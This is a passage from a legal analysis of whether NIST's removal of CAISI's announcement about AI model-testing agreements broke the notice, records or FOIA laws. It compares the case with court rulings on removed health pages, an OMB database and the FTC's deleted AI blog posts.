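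No court appears to have applied these tests to CAISI's announcement, so any answer must be inferred from the texts. No law required CAISI to publish the announcement, and its five paragraphs cost almost nothing. The other two examples fit better, because the agreements were national news and the page contained nearly everything the public knew about them. But people return to or act on data such as economic indicators and crop reports, while most readers needed CAISI's news only once.

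The announcement's format as a press release also counts against a duty to give notice. OMB's 2002 guidelines under a related law, the Information Quality Act, exclude press releases from their definition of "dissemination". The guidelines do not settle what the Paperwork Reduction Act means, but NIST's lawyers would surely cite them. NIST could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to give notice.

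### The health pages removed in 2025

The best support for the opposite view comes from a lawsuit about medical information. On 29 January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management gave other agencies two days to take down web pages that promoted "gender ideology". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the FDA removed pages without notice, including some on HIV, contraception and the design of clinical trials. Doctors for America, an association of physicians and medical trainees, sued on 4 February. A week later Judge John Bates ordered the agencies to restore the pages by the end of the day.

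In his opinion on that emergency order, *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), Bates gave "significant" its dictionary meaning, roughly "important". The health pages easily qualified. One doctor told the court that without them she could not do her job properly during a chlamydia outbreak at a Chicago high school. Bates found that the health department and the Centers for Disease Control had probably broken the notice rule.

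Bates also found that the agencies had probably acted arbitrarily, because they gave no reasons and ignored doctors' reliance on the pages. The nearest thing to a duty to explain a removal comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review an agency's "final" actions, meaning those that complete a decision and affect someone's rights or have legal consequences. Bates found that the removals met this test because they affected the public's right to notice. If CAISI's page was not significant enough to require notice, a challenger would have to show that its removal had some other legal consequence before a court could demand an explanation.

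The government did not accept Bates's reading of "significant". In May 2025 it told the court it had reviewed the disputed pages and found none that met the test. It offered at least two weeks' notice for four of them "as a courtesy to the public". Doctors for America objected that this "drastically rearranges the backdrop" against which Bates had let his emergency order expire.

Bates ruled for the doctors again in July. He set aside the personnel office's memo and the health department's guidance, and ordered the agencies to restore the pages they had removed because of them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, he found that the personnel office had exceeded its authority and that staff had received two days' notice or less and no detailed reasons. His reasoning did not depend on whether each page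 was significant. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies' Webpages, Data*, he wrote that the government "is free to say what it wants" but had to follow the procedures Congress had set.

The health agencies and CAISI both removed material without notice, reportedly on instructions from outside. The personnel office put its order in a memo, which a court could review and set aside, but no written instruction about CAISI's page has come to light. The health agencies also removed many pages, some of them decades old, that doctors used to treat patients, while CAISI removed one announcement that was about three days old.

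### Who could sue

A more recent ruling would make a case about CAISI's page harder to bring. In March 2026, another judge of the same court dismissed a suit over four government mapping tools, which showed information such as pollution and climate risks. *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) held that the environmental groups had no standing, the legal injury needed to sue. The judge wrote that Section 3506 was "not a public-disclosure law". It requires fair access to information an agency has distributed, but does not make the agency publish anything. The groups could also get the underlying data elsewhere.

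Both points would hurt a challenger here, because CAISI published its announcement voluntarily and the full text survives on other websites. Bates was not persuaded by the government's suggestion that doctors use the Internet Archive, since it does not save every page and search engines do not show its copies. Those objections are weaker for a five-paragraph text that a trade news site had reprinted in full. Still, one trial judge's ruling does not bind another, and the *Sierra Club* opinion acknowledged that appeals court decisions conflict on when an organisation can sue over lost information.

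Challengers do better when Congress has ordered an agency to publish. In March 2025 OMB took down a public database of its decisions on when agencies could spend their money. Two spending laws passed in 2022 required OMB to post each decision within two business days. Judge Emmet Sullivan's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) held that the removal violated those laws and the Paperwork Reduction Act's rule on timely access. OMB appealed, and the plaintiffs filed their *Appellees' Brief* (2026) that April. No comparable law requires CAISI to publish its testing agreements.

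Even a successful claim about notice might have achieved little, because the rule only delays a removal. If NIST had given two weeks' notice on 8 May, it could have removed the page on 22 May, the day after Trump's cancelled signing ceremony.

### Whether NIST had to keep a copy

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve records, whether or not the public can see them online. It defines records as information in any form that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that is worth keeping as evidence of what the agency did. An announcement of agreements with three of the largest AI developers fits that definition. Under section 3314 of title 44, an agency may destroy records only through the procedures in the law, usually by following a schedule approved by the National Archives.

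In the National Archives' regulations, "removal" means letting a record leave an agency's custody without permission. An agency that takes a page off its public website but keeps it in its own files has not removed a record in this sense. In its 2005 guidance on web records, the Archives tells agencies to manage web content as records and decide how long to keep it, but does not require them to leave every page online. NIST could therefore comply by saving the announcement, even if it never showed it to the public again. Copies that survive outside the agency would not meet this obligation for NIST.

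In 2018, the Government Publishing Office, whose job includes giving the public access to federal documents, was unsure how carefully agencies preserved their digital publications. It commissioned a study from Brock, David and Miller (2018), *Disseminating and Preserving Digital Public Information*, to find out how agencies catalogue and preserve them.

Nobody appears to have accused NIST of destroying the announcement. The messages about taking it down matter more to the unanswered questions. Any emails at NIST or the Commerce Department giving or discussing the instruction would normally also be records. So would texts about official business on a personal phone, which the sender would have 20 days to copy to a government account. A phone call leaves no written record of what was said unless somebody makes a note. The act requires agencies to document important decisions, but an official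 could argue that removing one web page was not important enough.

### The FTC's posts on AI

Eight months before CAISI's announcement disappeared, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was removing its own blog posts about AI. WIRED's *The FTC Is Disappearing Blog Posts About AI* (2025) identified three removed posts, all published under Lina Khan, the agency's chair during the Biden administration.

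One post, from July 2024, discussed "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Copies in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine showed that its address began redirecting to the home page of the FTC's Office of Technology on 1 September 2025. The address of an October 2023 post about consumers' worries over AI had begun redirecting there in late August. A third post, on AI and consumer harm, was also no longer available at its address. Two anonymous sources told WIRED that the Trump administration had removed the post on open-weight models. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the administration had given no explanation.

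This case looks much more like the CAISI case than the removal of the health pages does. The subject was AI, the agency gave no public reason, and old links led to a general page that did not mention the missing text. The evidence about who was responsible also came from anonymous sources.

The FTC posts, however, were published under previous leadership, and new officials often want to remove their predecessors' views. CAISI's announcement was only days old and described the current administration's own agreements, which apparently stayed in force after the page was removed. Politics does not fully explain the FTC's choices either, because the administration had encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan in July 2025, only weeks before the FTC removed its post about them.

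The FTC also removed more than 300 older posts earlier in Trump's second term. Fast Feed's *FTC Removes Posts Critical of Amazon, Microsoft, and AI Companies*, a short news digest, mentions concerns that this might conflict with the Federal Records Act. As with CAISI's page, compliance would depend on whether the agency had kept copies, which an outsider cannot tell from a dead link.

### What a freedom of information request could reach

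Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask an agency for its records without giving a reason. A request to NIST and the Commerce Department could name the three agreements and ask for all messages about the announcement sent between 5 and 12 May. The act covers only existing records, so a request could not make officials write an explanation. It would produce the "specific justifications" Khanna wanted from Lutnick only if somebody had written them down at the time.

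Agencies have 20 working days to respond to an ordinary FOIA request and can extend that in some cases. Sullivan noted in the OMB case that agencies rarely, if ever, meet FOIA's deadlines and that documents can take months or years to arrive.

NIST would have trouble refusing to confirm that the agreements exist, since it announced them. It could withhold parts of them under the exemption for confidential commercial information, which protects material companies normally keep private and gave the government on the understanding that it would stay private. Details of how a company hands over an unreleased model could well qualify. NIST would probably ask Google, Microsoft and xAI for their objections first. The exemption applies less clearly to terms the government helped write, such as an agreement's length. Another exemption, for properly classified information, might protect arrangements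 for classified testing.

If the agreements are cooperative research agreements, federal technology transfer law separately protects the companies' trade secrets and can keep some jointly produced results private for up to five years. Whichever exemption applied, NIST would have to release any part it could reasonably separate from the protected material. NIST seems most likely to release the signing dates and the length of the agreements, which were missing from the May announcement.

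A different exemption, for internal deliberations, would be relevant to the emails about the removal. It covers advice and debate before a decision, so NIST could probably withhold a message arguing about whether to take the page down. A message ordering staff to take it down is harder to withhold because it records the decision itself. Sullivan similarly viewed OMB's spending decisions as not deliberative because they were binding, even though OMB could change them later. The comparison is imperfect because a spending decision has legal force and an instruction to a web team may not.

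The White House has a stronger privilege for communications with the president and his close advisers about presidential decisions, which can cover final decisions as well as advice. If aides ordered the removal because of the planned executive order, as CNN's sources said, the government might claim this privilege. A court could reasonably question whether an instruction about a page on NIST's website revealed anything about the president's deliberations.

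FOIA does not apply to the president's immediate staff or to White House units that only advise him. It is more likely to apply to Cairncross's office, because Congress created the office and gave it duties of its own. A request to the Commerce Department could cover the department's copies of anything the White House had sent it, whether or not FOIA applies to the sender.

News coverage of the removal does not mention a FOIA request or a lawsuit about the page. Someone may still have filed a request, since requesters often don't disclose them until they receive documents or sue.
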